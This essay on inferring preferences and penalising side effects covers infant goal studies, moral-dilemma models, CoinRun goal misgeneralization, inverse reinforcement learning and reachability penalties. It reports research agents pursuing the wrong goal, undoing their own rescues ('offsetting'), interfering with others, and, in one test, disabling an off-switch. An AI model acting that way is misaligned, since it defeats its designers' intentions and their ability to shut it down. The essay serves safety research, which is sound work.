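Later researchers have had more success producing habits in people. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that people who trained for longer on a game-like phone app became less sensitive to the loss of an outcome's value. The most engaged players remained sensitive, although they had trained more and won more. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* produced inflexible responses in a single session of about an hour. However, the researchers had to exclude about half of the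 participants in one experiment and 30% in the next, and they had not yet compared the task with habits in daily life. Repetition can therefore produce habits in people under some conditions, but the number of repetitions alone does not determine who forms one.

### A hand reaching for one of two toys

An infant who watches someone reach for a toy faces the same question as the observer of the vase corridor. The person may be reaching for that toy, or she may be moving her arm to the left. In 1998, Woodward tested whether infants register the toy or the direction of the reach. The infants watched a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys, such as a bear on the left. Woodward then swapped the toys. In some trials the hand reached to the old place, which now held the other toy, and in others it reached for the original toy in its new place.

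Infants tend to look longer at what seems new to them. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, 2023) describes Woodward's finding that infants of six and nine months looked longer when the person reached to the same place for a different toy. They had apparently understood the first reaches as aimed at the bear. Woodward found no such pattern when a rod or a claw did the reaching.

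The first reaches fitted both a preference for the toy and a preference for the movement, so they gave the infants no evidence for choosing between the two. When the mover was a person, the infants assumed in advance that the preference was for the outcome, much like an IRL method in which rewards depend only on states. The experiment shows which assumption infants make, but not whether it is correct for a particular person. It also measures attention, so it shows that infants told the two events apart by the toy but leaves open how much they understand about wanting.

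One explanation for this readiness is that infants know from their own reaching what a reach is for. But Woo concluded that infants could infer the goals of reaches they could not yet make themselves.

Even after the toys are swapped, someone who takes the bear may want the bear or may want to avoid the ball next to it. Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) point out that researchers had usually assumed that infants would see the choice as wanting the bear. Both explanations predict the same choice wherever the toys stand, but a third toy would distinguish them. If the person only wants to avoid the ball, she will choose a new toy over the ball but have no preference between the new toy and the bear.

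### Consequences, norms and doing nothing

Moral psychologists long relied on dilemmas in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it to a track where it will kill one. They took approval of diverting it as a sign of concern for consequences, and disapproval as a sign of respect for a norm against killing. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* explains that people may also disapprove because they care less about the five lives or because they prefer not to act, which is what the norm requires in this dilemma. *Third- and concerned-party positions in moral dilemmas* adds that trolley cases alone can't separate respect for norms from a preference for inaction.

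Gawronski and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2017, the CNI model, which *Beyond Trolleyology* describes. They wrote each dilemma in four versions, varying whether the action does more good than harm and whether a moral norm forbids or requires it. The model then estimates sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to norms (N), and a general preference for inaction (I).

The model treats an answer as the result of up to three steps. With probability C, a person decides by the consequences. If she doesn't, she decides by the norm with probability N. If neither settles the matter, she chooses inaction with probability I. For a forbidden action with greater benefits than costs, this gives

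P(act) = C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

The first term covers people who act because of the benefits, and the second covers those who act although neither consequences nor norms move them. For example, suppose C is 0.3, N is 0.4 and I is 0.6.

| | Benefits greater than costs | Benefits smaller than costs |
|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids the action | 46.8% act | 16.8% act |
| Norm requires the action | 74.8% act | 44.8% act |

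Changing the benefits moves the share by 30 points in either row, so C is 0.3. Changing the norm moves it by 28 points in either column. The norm can affect only the 70% who did not decide by consequences, so N is 28/70 = 0.4. The remaining level of action then gives I. A researcher with only the trolley-like version would know only the 46.8% figure. She could explain it by people who always follow the norm unless they decide by consequences (C = 0.468 and N = 1), or by people who care about neither consequences nor norms and slightly prefer inaction (C = 0, N = 0 and I = 0.532).

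In the vase corridor, C corresponds roughly to a reward for an outcome and N to a penalty on a particular kind of act. Nothing there corresponds to I, because the woman has to walk one way or the other.

The estimates for norms and consequences depend on the assumed order of the steps. If people considered the norm first and the consequences second, the same four percentages would give N = 0.28 and C = 0.42, and consequences would appear to matter more than norms instead of less. The preference for inaction would still be 0.6. The percentages fit both orders exactly, so a researcher needs other grounds for choosing between them.

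Baron and Goodwin raised more basic objections in 2020. They argued that a preference for inaction partly explains why people respect norms against causing harm, so researchers should not subtract it as if it were separate. They also argued that participants may disagree with the researchers about which option has the better consequences or what the norm requires. A person who thinks an action will do more harm than the text states may refuse it because of its consequences, but the model will attribute her refusal to something else.

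The results also depend on which question participants answer. *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas* reports that, in the 2017 work, people who said what they would do preferred inaction more strongly, and were less sensitive to norms, than people who judged whether the action was acceptable. The original set had only 24 dilemmas. Other researchers later doubled it to make it more suitable for comparing individuals, according to the review *To kill or not to kill*.

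Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) also gave moral dilemmas to large language models and found that the models had a stronger bias towards inaction than people. Such a bias could come from the form of the question as well as from its moral content. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' answers. They concluded that earlier claims about the models' moral judgements did not hold up. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* likewise warns that models may favour an option because of its position or label.

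An experimenter can probe the effect of wording in the same way, by keeping the dilemma and changing which answer means inaction. Suppose a model answers "no" 80% of the time when asked whether it would pull the lever, and "no" 60% of the time when asked whether it would leave the lever alone. It chooses inaction 80% of the time with the first wording but only 40% with the second. Averaged over both wordings, it chooses inaction 60% of the time, so much of the apparent preference for inaction with the first wording was a preference for the word "no".

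### A coin at the end of the level

The designer of a reinforcement learning agent chooses its reward but may still not know what the trained agent will pursue. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which earns a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. In all 100,000 training levels the coin was at the right-hand end, so "go right" and "get the coin" led to the same behaviour.

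Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. The researchers compare this with the experimental unidentifiability that Amin and Singh described.

The agent's success rate would have hidden much of this. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), repeated the experiment, and its agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, since the coin often lies on the way. *CoinRun* suggests that the trained agent's small lead may come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. A probe therefore needs to measure how often a subject would reach the outcome by accident.

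Langosco and colleagues separated the two goals by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels (about 2,000). The agent became much more likely to go for the coin, and using more such levels increased that likelihood further. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found that the agent learned to find coins anywhere even when the training coins were spread over only the rightmost 20% of each level.

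The same remedy worked more slowly in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. When they varied the cheese's position during training, over larger and larger regions around the corner, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. Going to the corner no longer earns the full reward once the cheese is sometimes elsewhere, so the training data distinguish the two goals. But a learner may still settle on the corner if that goal is easier to learn and earns nearly as much reward. So even when two settings are enough in theory to identify a reward, an agent trained in them may not learn it.

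Langosco and colleagues also needed a second test to find out what the agent in CoinRun had learned. It might have learned to move right, or to head for the wall at the end of each level, where the coin had always been. They built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and walked through it every time.

The agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward lay ahead and was used to train the actor. The reward was for the coin, but the critic's estimates were highest when the agent was just short of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. Like the rats that had learned both a place and a turn, the agent had two tendencies. The actor moved right and the critic rated the wall highly, but the agent's movements showed only the first tendency.

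Walking through the wall still doesn't show that the agent had a preference about an act. It may have learned to press the button for "right", or to be as far to the right as possible, which is a state of the world. Swapping the controls, so that the button for "right" moved the agent left, wouldn't separate the two. This agent chose its moves from the current image alone, without memory, and a single image would look the same with the controls swapped, so it would press the same button whichever it had learned. A probe can be informative only if the subject can detect the change it makes.

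Two of the other experiments concern outcomes only. One agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had learned the colour and not the shape. Another agent earned reward for opening chests, which required keys, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Chandra and colleagues had assumed that an agent next to a key wants what the key opens, which would have been wrong about this agent.

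A subject may also fail a probe because it is confused. Langosco and colleagues tested a way to distinguish confusion from a wrong goal in a grid of 20 by 20 squares. They compared how well a path fitted an agent heading for some square with how well it fitted a fixed rule for reacting to nearby squares. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths leading efficiently to the wrong square came from an agent with a goal, but only 0.07 for paths that wandered after a change of starting point. They acknowledge that the method needs a list of possible goals and quickly requires too much computation in larger worlds.

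### Learned rewards in altered mazes and bodies

Researchers can also test a reward inferred by an IRL method by training a new agent on it in a changed environment. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) did this in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* with two versions of their method, one that could reward both actions and states and one that could reward only states.

In the first test, a point had to get around a wall to reach a target in a small maze. The way around was on the left during the demonstrations and on the right during the test. In the second, the researchers disabled and shrank two front legs of a simulated four-legged "ant" that had already learned to run forwards. Each score is an average of five runs, and higher scores are better.

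| What the new agent had | Maze with the wall moved | Ant with two legs disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred reward on states only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| Inferred reward on states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Copy of the demonstrator's policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

With the reward that depended only on states, the point reached the target almost as well as with the true reward. The ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its two hind legs, which the demonstrator had never done, but it scored less than half of what was possible with the true reward. The reward that could depend on actions did about as badly as copying the policy. In the maze, it encouraged the point to take its old path, which the wall now blocked.

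Fu and colleagues attribute the failure to the reward that equals the logarithm of the policy. In a small random environment with 16 states and four actions per state, the method that restricted the reward to depend only on the state recovered the true reward, while the unrestricted method learned a version of the policy's logarithm. When the researchers then changed the effects of the actions, the unrestricted reward led to behaviour only slightly better than random.

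Testing in the original environment would have favoured the wrong version, the unrestricted method. It scored 1,839.8 with an unaltered half-cheetah, compared with 891.9 for the restricted method. With an unaltered ant, the unrestricted method scored 1,238.6 and the restricted one 1,089.3.

The restricted method had an advantage in the maze because the demonstrator's aim was to be in a certain place, so excluding rewards for actions excluded only wrong answers. If the demonstrator had been a woman with the act penalty, the same restriction would have excluded the right answer. The experiment shows that assuming rewards depend only on states helps a reward carry over when the assumption is correct, but it does not show that the assumption is correct for people.

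Researchers still use such tests, and newer methods do better on some of them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning on Ant Leg 1,3 disabled (Target)*, a page on the benchmark-results website Wizwand, lists scores on an ant with two disabled legs of 2,918 for a 2025 method called TraIRL, 2,098 for a variant of Fu and colleagues' method, and 3,369 for an expert. Wizwand's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning on Point Maze Flipped* lists normalised scores on a flipped maze of 96 for a 2026 method called TRIRL and 6 for Fu and colleagues' method. Their method had come close to the true reward in the maze with the moved wall, so success after one change to a maze is weak evidence of success after another.

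## Not causing a loss and preventing one

In the altered mazes, only the agent changed anything. A house usually contains other people and animals, and the three readings of the vase differ most when a person or animal is about to break it.

Suppose a cat is about to knock the vase off its stand, and the woman can either catch it with negligible effort or stand by. With the outcome reward, catching the vase is worth the same 2.197 to her as taking the long way, so she catches it 90% of the time. The act penalty applies to neither choice, because neither involves walking the short way. The causation penalty doesn't apply either, because the vase would have broken had she done nothing. With either penalty, she is therefore indifferent and catches the vase half the time. A robot that had one of these penalties and always took the better action would stand by if catching the vase took any effort.

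Suppose the vase belongs to the woman's sister, who has decided to smash it and use the pieces in a mosaic. A robot that has copied the woman's values can take the vase from the sister or stand by. The outcome reward depends only on whether the vase is whole, so the numbers are the same as for the cat, and the robot takes the vase 90% of the time.

| Reading | Unbreakable vase: takes the long way | Cat: catches the vase | Sister: takes the vase from her |
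|---|---|---|---|
| Act penalty | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Causation penalty | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Outcome reward | 50% | 90% | 90% |

The test with the unbreakable vase detects the act penalty and the test with the cat detects the outcome reward, so an observer who runs both can tell all three readings apart without waiting for the woman to move out. The cat test also measures mixtures directly. The gap between catching the vase and standing by is 9w, whatever the act penalty, so w is 0.122 for a woman who catches it 75% of the time. The cat should be gentle, since a woman who is afraid of scratches may stand by even though she wants the vase whole.

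No value of w produces a robot that saves the vase from the cat but lets the sister smash it. That behaviour would require another term in the reward, such as one for breakages the owner hasn't agreed to. A designer can include the owner's consent in the outcome, just as they can include who broke the vase, but the trips through the corridor give no evidence about how much weight consent should have.

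### Penalties that compare the world with a baseline

Designers face the same choice when they try to prevent side effects without listing them all. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a general penalty from the reward for the task:

total reward = task reward − β × deviation of the present state from a baseline state

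The weight β determines how much the penalty matters. The designer also has to choose the baseline and a way of measuring the deviation.

A penalty has to permit some side effects. In one of the paper's examples, a robot's quickest route leads through a vase. In another, the robot must break eggs to make an omelette. A strict rule against irreversible changes would protect the vase but forbid the omelette, however much anyone wanted it. A penalty can be outweighed by a large enough benefit. Suppose breaking the vase and breaking the eggs each carry a penalty of 2. If the quickest route saves time worth 0.5 and the omelette is worth 10, the robot avoids the vase and breaks the eggs.

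The robot breaks the eggs because the reward for the omelette is large. It has no information about whether anyone minds broken eggs, which is the kind of thing RLSP tried to infer from the state of Alice's house. If the time saved were worth 3, it would break the vase too.

Krakovna and colleagues compare three baselines:

- The *starting state* is the state of the world when the agent began.
- The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since then.
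- The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced it, and Krakovna and colleagues adopted a variant when they revised their paper.

The measure of deviation is based on reachability. The reachability of state y from state x, written R(x; y), is 1 if the agent is already in y, γ^N if the quickest route takes N steps, and 0 if the agent can't get there. In the undiscounted version γ is 1, so R(x; y) is 1 whenever the agent can get from x to y, however long it takes.

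The simplest measure is *unreachability*, 1 − R(present; baseline). It reaches its maximum after any irreversible change, so a robot that has broken one vase pays nothing more for breaking a hundred. *Relative reachability* instead asks how many states the agent can no longer reach:

deviation = average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(present; s), 0)

Suppose the only thing that can change in a house is whether one vase is whole or broken, and nobody can mend it. The robot can reach both states while the vase is whole, but only the broken state after it breaks. Without discounting, breaking the vase therefore gives a deviation of 0.5.

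The deviation grows with each broken vase, but by less each time. Each break halves the number of states that remain reachable, so the first adds 0.5, the second 0.25 and the tenth about 0.001. A robot that had already broken nine vases would have little reason to avoid breaking a tenth. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people value being able to reach them, which could correct this if someone supplied suitable weights.

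### Sushi, a conveyor belt and a box

Krakovna and colleagues tested the combinations in small grid worlds. They scored each agent with a performance measure the agent couldn't observe, scaled so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 meant the undesired behaviour.

In the sushi environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 for reaching a goal square, and knocking the dish off the belt doesn't change how quickly it can get there. With relative reachability and the starting-state baseline, the agent removed the dish and scored 0. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, the agent can't reach any state that contains the dish, so the penalty gave it a reason to stop the meal. Krakovna and colleagues use *interference* to mean preventing a change that others, or nature, would have brought about and that the agent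 should have allowed. With either inaction baseline, the agent left the dish alone, because the customer would have eaten it even if the agent had done nothing.

Unreachability with the starting-state baseline also passed this test, but its penalty had no influence on what the agent did. The starting state became unreachable whatever the agent chose, so the penalty was always at its maximum.

In the second environment, the belt carries a vase that breaks if it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 for taking it off. With the inaction baseline and discounted relative reachability, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*, because the agent undoes its own work to return to the baseline. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counted as a deviation at every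 later step. With the stepwise baseline, the agent left the vase off the belt, since any penalty for removing it applied only once.

The third environment tests the measure of deviation. A box blocks the way to the goal, and the shortest path pushes it into a corner, where it can't be moved again. A slightly longer path pushes it to the side. Both pushes are strictly irreversible, because even if the agent moves the box back, the agent ends up on the other side of the box. Unreachability therefore gave both pushes the maximum penalty, and the agent took the short path with every baseline. Relative reachability gave a larger penalty for pushing the box into the corner, and the agent took the longer path.

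| Relative reachability with | Sushi | Vase on the belt | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | takes the dish away | saves the vase | spares the corner |
| Inaction | leaves the dish | puts the vase back | spares the corner |
| Stepwise inaction | leaves the dish | saves the vase | spares the corner |

The middle entry is for the discounted measure. Without discounting, taking the vase off the belt makes no state unreachable, so the agent had no penalty to undo and left the vase safely off the belt.

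The good scores reflect a favourable choice of β, the penalty's weight. For each penalty in each environment, the researchers tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on the hidden performance measure. A designer who could compute that measure would not need a general penalty. The failures are stronger evidence than the successes because none of the eight weights prevented them.

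### Baselines as preferences about the vase

Krakovna and colleagues write about penalties that a designer adds, and don't compare them with preferences inferred from a person's behaviour. The comparison here is an inference from their definitions. It uses the undiscounted measure in the house with one vase, and an agent that chooses by the softmax rule with a noise of 1.

With the starting-state baseline, a broken vase incurs a penalty of 0.5β at every step forever, for a discounted total of 5β, or 2.197 if β is 0.439. A fixed penalty for every step with a broken vase differs only by a constant from a fixed reward for every step with a whole one, so the robot behaves as if it had the outcome reward. It takes the long way 90% of the time, catches the vase 90% of the time when the cat knocks it, and obstructs the sister just as often.

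With the stepwise baseline, the robot receives a single penalty of 0.5β for breaking a vase that would otherwise have stood. There is no further penalty because, at the next step, the vase would be broken even if the robot did nothing. If β is 4.394, the penalty is 2.197, exactly the causation penalty. The robot receives no penalty for standing by while the cat breaks the vase or for catching it, so it does each half the time.

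Both baselines compare states of the house, so a robot with either one would stop avoiding the short way once the vase was unbreakable, whereas a robot with the act penalty would not.

The starting-state baseline differs from the outcome reward if the vase is already broken when the robot arrives but can be glued back together. The outcome reward would give the robot a reason to repair it, but a penalty for departing from the starting state would not. Such a penalty discourages changes to whatever was there at the start, good or bad. Krakovna and colleagues expected RLSP to interfere in changing surroundings because it also uses the starting state as its reference point, but they did not test this.

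### Damage that comes later

The stepwise baseline behaves like the causation penalty only if the damage is immediate. If a robot drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. When it hits the ground, it would break whatever the robot did at that moment, so comparing the two states directly never reveals the loss. The usual remedy is an *inaction rollout*. After each action, the robot simulates what would happen if it did nothing from then on, starting once from the state it has reached and once from the baseline state. The vase breaks in only the first simulation, so the robot incurs the penalty when it lets go.

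*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a case where this remedy fails. A robot has to leave the house to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase.

1. The robot opens the door. The rollout shows the vase breaking, so the robot pays the penalty, say 2.197.
2. Outside, it can close the door or walk on. If it did nothing at this point, the vase would break, so a broken vase is now the baseline.
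3. Walking on therefore costs nothing more, and closing the door doesn't refund what the robot has paid. The robot leaves the door open and the vase breaks.

A person with a causation penalty would probably blame herself for that vase, because it would have stood if she had stayed at home. She imagines having done nothing since the start of the errand, while the stepwise baseline assumes inaction only from the latest step. This difference doesn't arise in the corridor, where she makes only one choice.

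The inaction baseline gives the robot a reason to close the door, because the vase would be intact if the robot had never left. But the same baseline made the agent put the rescued vase back on the belt. In both cases the agent undoes an effect of its own earlier action, and people want this only in the case of the door. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the difference to the task, since saving the vase from the belt was the purpose of the task, while the draught was a by-product of going to the shop. They suggest keeping the inaction baseline and giving the task reward at every step on which the vase is safe, so that the agent would lose reward by putting it back. This works by rewarding the agent for an outcome, the vase being safe, which the designer has to think of in advance.

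Chance complicates the comparison further. In another example from Krakovna and colleagues, a person walks into the room and knocks over a vase on 10% of visits. The robot should not interfere on those visits, and should not break the vase on the others. A baseline that averages over all visits can't require both. The robot would have to know what would have happened on this particular visit if it had not acted. In a simulation it can replay the same random events without its own action, but Krakovna and colleagues see no clear way to do this outside a simulation.

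### A person trapped in a vat

The 2020 paper also formally defines interference, using the case where the task reward is removed and only the added reward for avoiding side effects remains. The agent has an *interference incentive* if it can then earn more reward than it would by following the baseline policy, such as doing nothing.

By this definition, wanting to save the vase from either the cat or the sister is an interference incentive. The definition leaves out whether the agent should have allowed the change, which is what people disagree about in such cases. Krakovna and colleagues accept this, writing that doing nothing can have bad results, but that these are not side effects because the agent doesn't cause them.

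That position is hard to accept when the loss is a life. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, based a test on a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a valuable water vat to save a child who has fallen in. Their simulated agent earned 1 for reaching a goal and lost 0.01 for each step. It could smash vats, which was irreversible, and the task reward did not depend on vats or the people trapped in them. The researchers added a penalty for side effects, an incentive based on empathy, or both. The table gives results from two rooms where a vat stood on the shortest path.

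| What the agent's reward included | Empty vat left whole | Trapped person rescued |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | 3.8% | 98.7% |
| Goal and side-effect penalty | 99.5% | 0.3% |
| Goal and empathy | 0.7% | 100% |
| Goal, penalty and empathy | 99.2% | 99.8% |

The agent without additions rescued people only because they were in its way. In two other rooms, where a rescue required a detour, its rescue rates were 0% and 3.5%. The penalty alone, which compares each action with doing nothing, stopped it from smashing vats even when someone was inside. With empathy alone, it smashed the empty vat as well as the occupied one. With both the penalty and empathy, it smashed only the occupied vat.

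An agent that walks into a vat is trapped until the episode ends, so it learns that being in a vat is bad for reaching goals. The empathy term applies this estimate to the other person's position. This adds an outcome reward for other people's situations to something close to a causation penalty for objects. None of the six environments included somebody who wanted to stay in the vat, so the experiment tests the equivalent of the cat case but not the sister case.

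### Attainable utility and future tasks

Relative reachability treats every state as equally worth reaching. Turner and colleagues instead measured how well the agent could pursue various other goals. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions and penalises changes in its ability to collect them:

penalty for an action = sum over auxiliary rewards of |Q(state, action) − Q(state, doing nothing)|

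The auxiliary rewards can be random, because an action like breaking factory equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designer failed to specify. In small grid worlds, five random rewards were enough to prevent most side effects.

The vertical bars mean that gains count as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent that expects to be shut down can increase its ability to pursue almost any goal by disabling its off-switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. In their tests, the agent disabled the switch when only losses counted, but not under the full method. When they used the starting state as the baseline, the agent stopped a moving pallet that it should have let pass. With the inaction baseline, it put a rescued vase back on the belt.

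However, counting gains raises the penalty for rescue. If the undiscounted reachability penalty in the house with one vase also counted gains, the penalty for catching the vase would be 2.197, the same as for breaking one. The robot would then catch it only 10% of the time, so it would no longer behave like a person with the causation penalty, who doesn't mind saving things. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalising all differences can impede desirable changes.

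*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife, a game in which patterns of living cells can grow and die by themselves. With a single learned auxiliary reward, the agent caused between 28% and about 75% of the side effects of an agent without a penalty, depending on the task. The paper also tested a simple penalty for every difference from the starting state, which prevented more damage than attainable utility preservation in two tasks where little moved by itself. In the task where new cells kept appearing at random, the agent with the simple penalty wandered and usually earned nothing. The agent with attainable utility preservation earned 111% of the unpenalised agent's reward there and caused 39% of its side effects. A much larger weight on the penalty made it stop moving.

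The future-task method, from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, is based on the idea that side effects matter because somebody may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. The agent gets an extra reward for being able to reach a randomly chosen future goal. By itself, this reward leads to interference, since a robot that might have to fetch the sushi tomorrow has a reason to take it from the customer today. The method therefore adds an imaginary second agent that has done nothing so far and then pursues the same future goal. The real agent gets the extra reward only when both have reached the goal, so it gains nothing by preserving options that the idle agent would have lost.

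In the sushi environment, the agent interfered in every episode without this comparison and in none with it. A version that used a neural network to estimate the values, as larger environments would require, interfered 0.64 times per episode without the comparison and 0.05 times with it. In deterministic environments, the method gives the same incentives as relative reachability. Its weight was also chosen more realistically, as the largest one that still let the agent complete its task, which requires no knowledge of the hidden performance measure.

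Later work has used these ideas in larger designs. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks several aims in strict order and puts a version of the attainable-utility penalty above the task. If that penalty applies to breaking an egg, no reward for an omelette can outweigh it, so strict ranking gives up the flexibility needed in the omelette example. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects that the attainable-utility and future-task methods protect the agent's own options, when the concern is harm to other people. A robot on wheels, for example, might lose few of its own options by blocking a staircase that everybody else uses.

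*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly looked for side effects when evaluating language models that operate software tools, for example by having another model imitate the tools so that a risky action does no damage. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes classes of reversibility for such agents' actions. Reversibility alone doesn't distinguish a loss the agent causes from one it fails to prevent, because the vase is equally broken in both cases.

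### What counts as doing nothing

Both inaction baselines assume that the agent has a neutral way to do nothing, as a robot standing in a corridor does. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a robot driving a car on a winding road has no such option, because the car crashes if the robot does nothing. The stepwise baseline then compares every action with a crash, so the robot incurs no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats, which the crash would have ruined anyway. A penalty that also counted gains would be worse, since it would penalize the robot for staying on the road.

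Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better default for the car, such as following the road, but note that such defaults are hard to define without reference to the task. The 2020 paper takes the baseline policy as given and leaves the choice of baseline to later work. The causation penalty also depends on this choice. If the woman is already holding the vase, "doing nothing" might mean keeping her grip or letting go, and she causes the breakage by dropping it only if it means keeping her grip.

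One response is to agree on the default in advance. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes pricing the actions of AI agents much as an insurer would. An action counts as having a side effect if it changes designated parts of the outside world, such as financial records, compared with a default "no-op" specified in a contract, and the agent can't readily reverse the change. The operator therefore can't choose a convenient default after seeing the price, but the parties could still agree on a bad one.

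*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures harm against a reference action, which the designer can specify directly or take from an existing policy. The choice of reference action can determine whether a treatment counts as harmful. Suppose an operation saves a patient's life but leaves her with a limp, when a milder treatment would have cured her completely. The operation harmed her compared with the milder treatment, but not compared with no treatment.

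Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, avoid the need for a neutral action by imagining that nobody had deployed the agent. Comparing the robot's behaviour with having no robot can give a different result from comparing it with an idle robot. Suppose the sister leaves her vase near the edge of a shelf because she trusts the robot to watch it, and the robot stands by while the cat knocks it off. An idle robot would also have let the vase break, so by that comparison standing by causes no loss. But if there had been no robot, she would have put the vase somewhere safe, so the robot's presence has led to a loss.

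Marklund and colleagues measure such losses by the designer's preferences, and call an agent's performance detrimental if it leaves the designer worse off than having no agent. To distinguish an accident from a catastrophe, they add a second reference point, the value of a world that develops independently of what people want. If the house is worth 100 without the robot and would be worth 0 with its contents arranged at random, losing a vase worth 2.197 lowers the value by about 2% of the difference between those two points.

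The size of the loss still depends on which reward function the designer has. Suppose the robot serves the woman from the corridor, and the sister's vase has just fallen from the shelf. The loss from the robot's presence is 2.197 if the woman has the outcome reward, but zero if she has the act penalty, since nobody walked the short way. Marklund and colleagues average over the possible reward functions to account for uncertainty, so if these two were equally likely, the expected loss would be about 1.1.

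## How to act while both readings remain open

A robot can also choose what to do by averaging over the possible reward functions, as Marklund and colleagues do to measure a loss. Suppose a cat on a shelf is slowly pushing the vase towards the edge. The woman from the corridor is reading underneath, and her robot would have to reach over her to take the vase. If she has the outcome reward, saving the vase is worth 10 to her. If she has only the act penalty or the causation penalty, she doesn't care about the vase itself and would mind the interference, so taking the vase is worth −4. Standing by is worth 0. The robot also has time to ask her first and then do as she says, but asking subtracts 1 for the interruption.

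Let p be the probability that she wants the vase saved.

intervening: 10p − 4(1 − p) = 14p − 4

standing by: 0

asking: 10p − 1

Asking is better than standing by if p is above 0.1, and better than intervening if p is below 0.75. A robot that couldn't ask would intervene whenever p was above 4/14, or about 0.29.

| p | Intervene | Stand by | Ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −3.3 | 0 | −0.5 | stand by |
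| 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 4 | ask |
| 0.9 | 8.6 | 0 | 8 | intervene |

Her trips through the corridor don't change p, because both readings fit them equally well. Trips past an unbreakable vase would help distinguish the readings. If the robot starts with even odds between the outcome reward and the act penalty, and she then goes the long way round the unbreakable vase five times in a row, p falls to 0.05 and the robot can stand by without bothering her.

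The range in which asking is best depends on the penalty for asking and how good the answer is. If the penalty for each question were more than about 2.9, asking would never be best. If she misheard the robot and answered wrongly one time in ten, asking would be best only for p between 0.15 and 0.57. If one answer settled the matter for ten such occasions, asking would be best for any p between 0.01 and 0.975. A robot that will live with her for years should therefore ask more readily than one that is there for only an afternoon.

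### Worst cases and regrets

A designer without a good estimate of p may want a rule that doesn't need one. The best-known cautious rule is to choose the action whose worst possible result is least bad. In the cat example, leaving aside the option of asking, which action that is depends on an arbitrary choice of zero.

| Scoring | Action | She wants the vase saved | She minds interference | Worst case |
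|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken vase = 0 | intervene | 10 | −4 | −4 |
| Broken vase = 0 | stand by | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Saved vase = 0, broken = −10 | intervene | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| Saved vase = 0, broken = −10 | stand by | −10 | 0 | −10 |

Under the first scoring the robot stands by, and under the second it intervenes. Her preferences are the same in both, since a saved vase is worth 10 more to her than a broken one if she wants it saved. The second scoring only subtracts 10 from every score under that reading. The robot can't detect an added constant from her behaviour, but the constant matters if the robot compares a score from one reading with a score from another. A robot that maximises the average makes the same choice under both scorings, because the change lowers the average for both actions by 10p.

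*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) uses a different cautious rule, *minimax regret*. An action's regret under a reward function is how much worse it does than the best action under that function. The robot picks the action whose largest regret is smallest. Intervening has a regret of 0 if she wants the vase saved and 4 if she minds interference, while standing by has a regret of 10 in the first case and 0 in the second. The robot therefore intervenes under both scorings, because each comparison stays within one reading and the constant cancels. Whichever reading is true, no other choice would have been better by more than 4.

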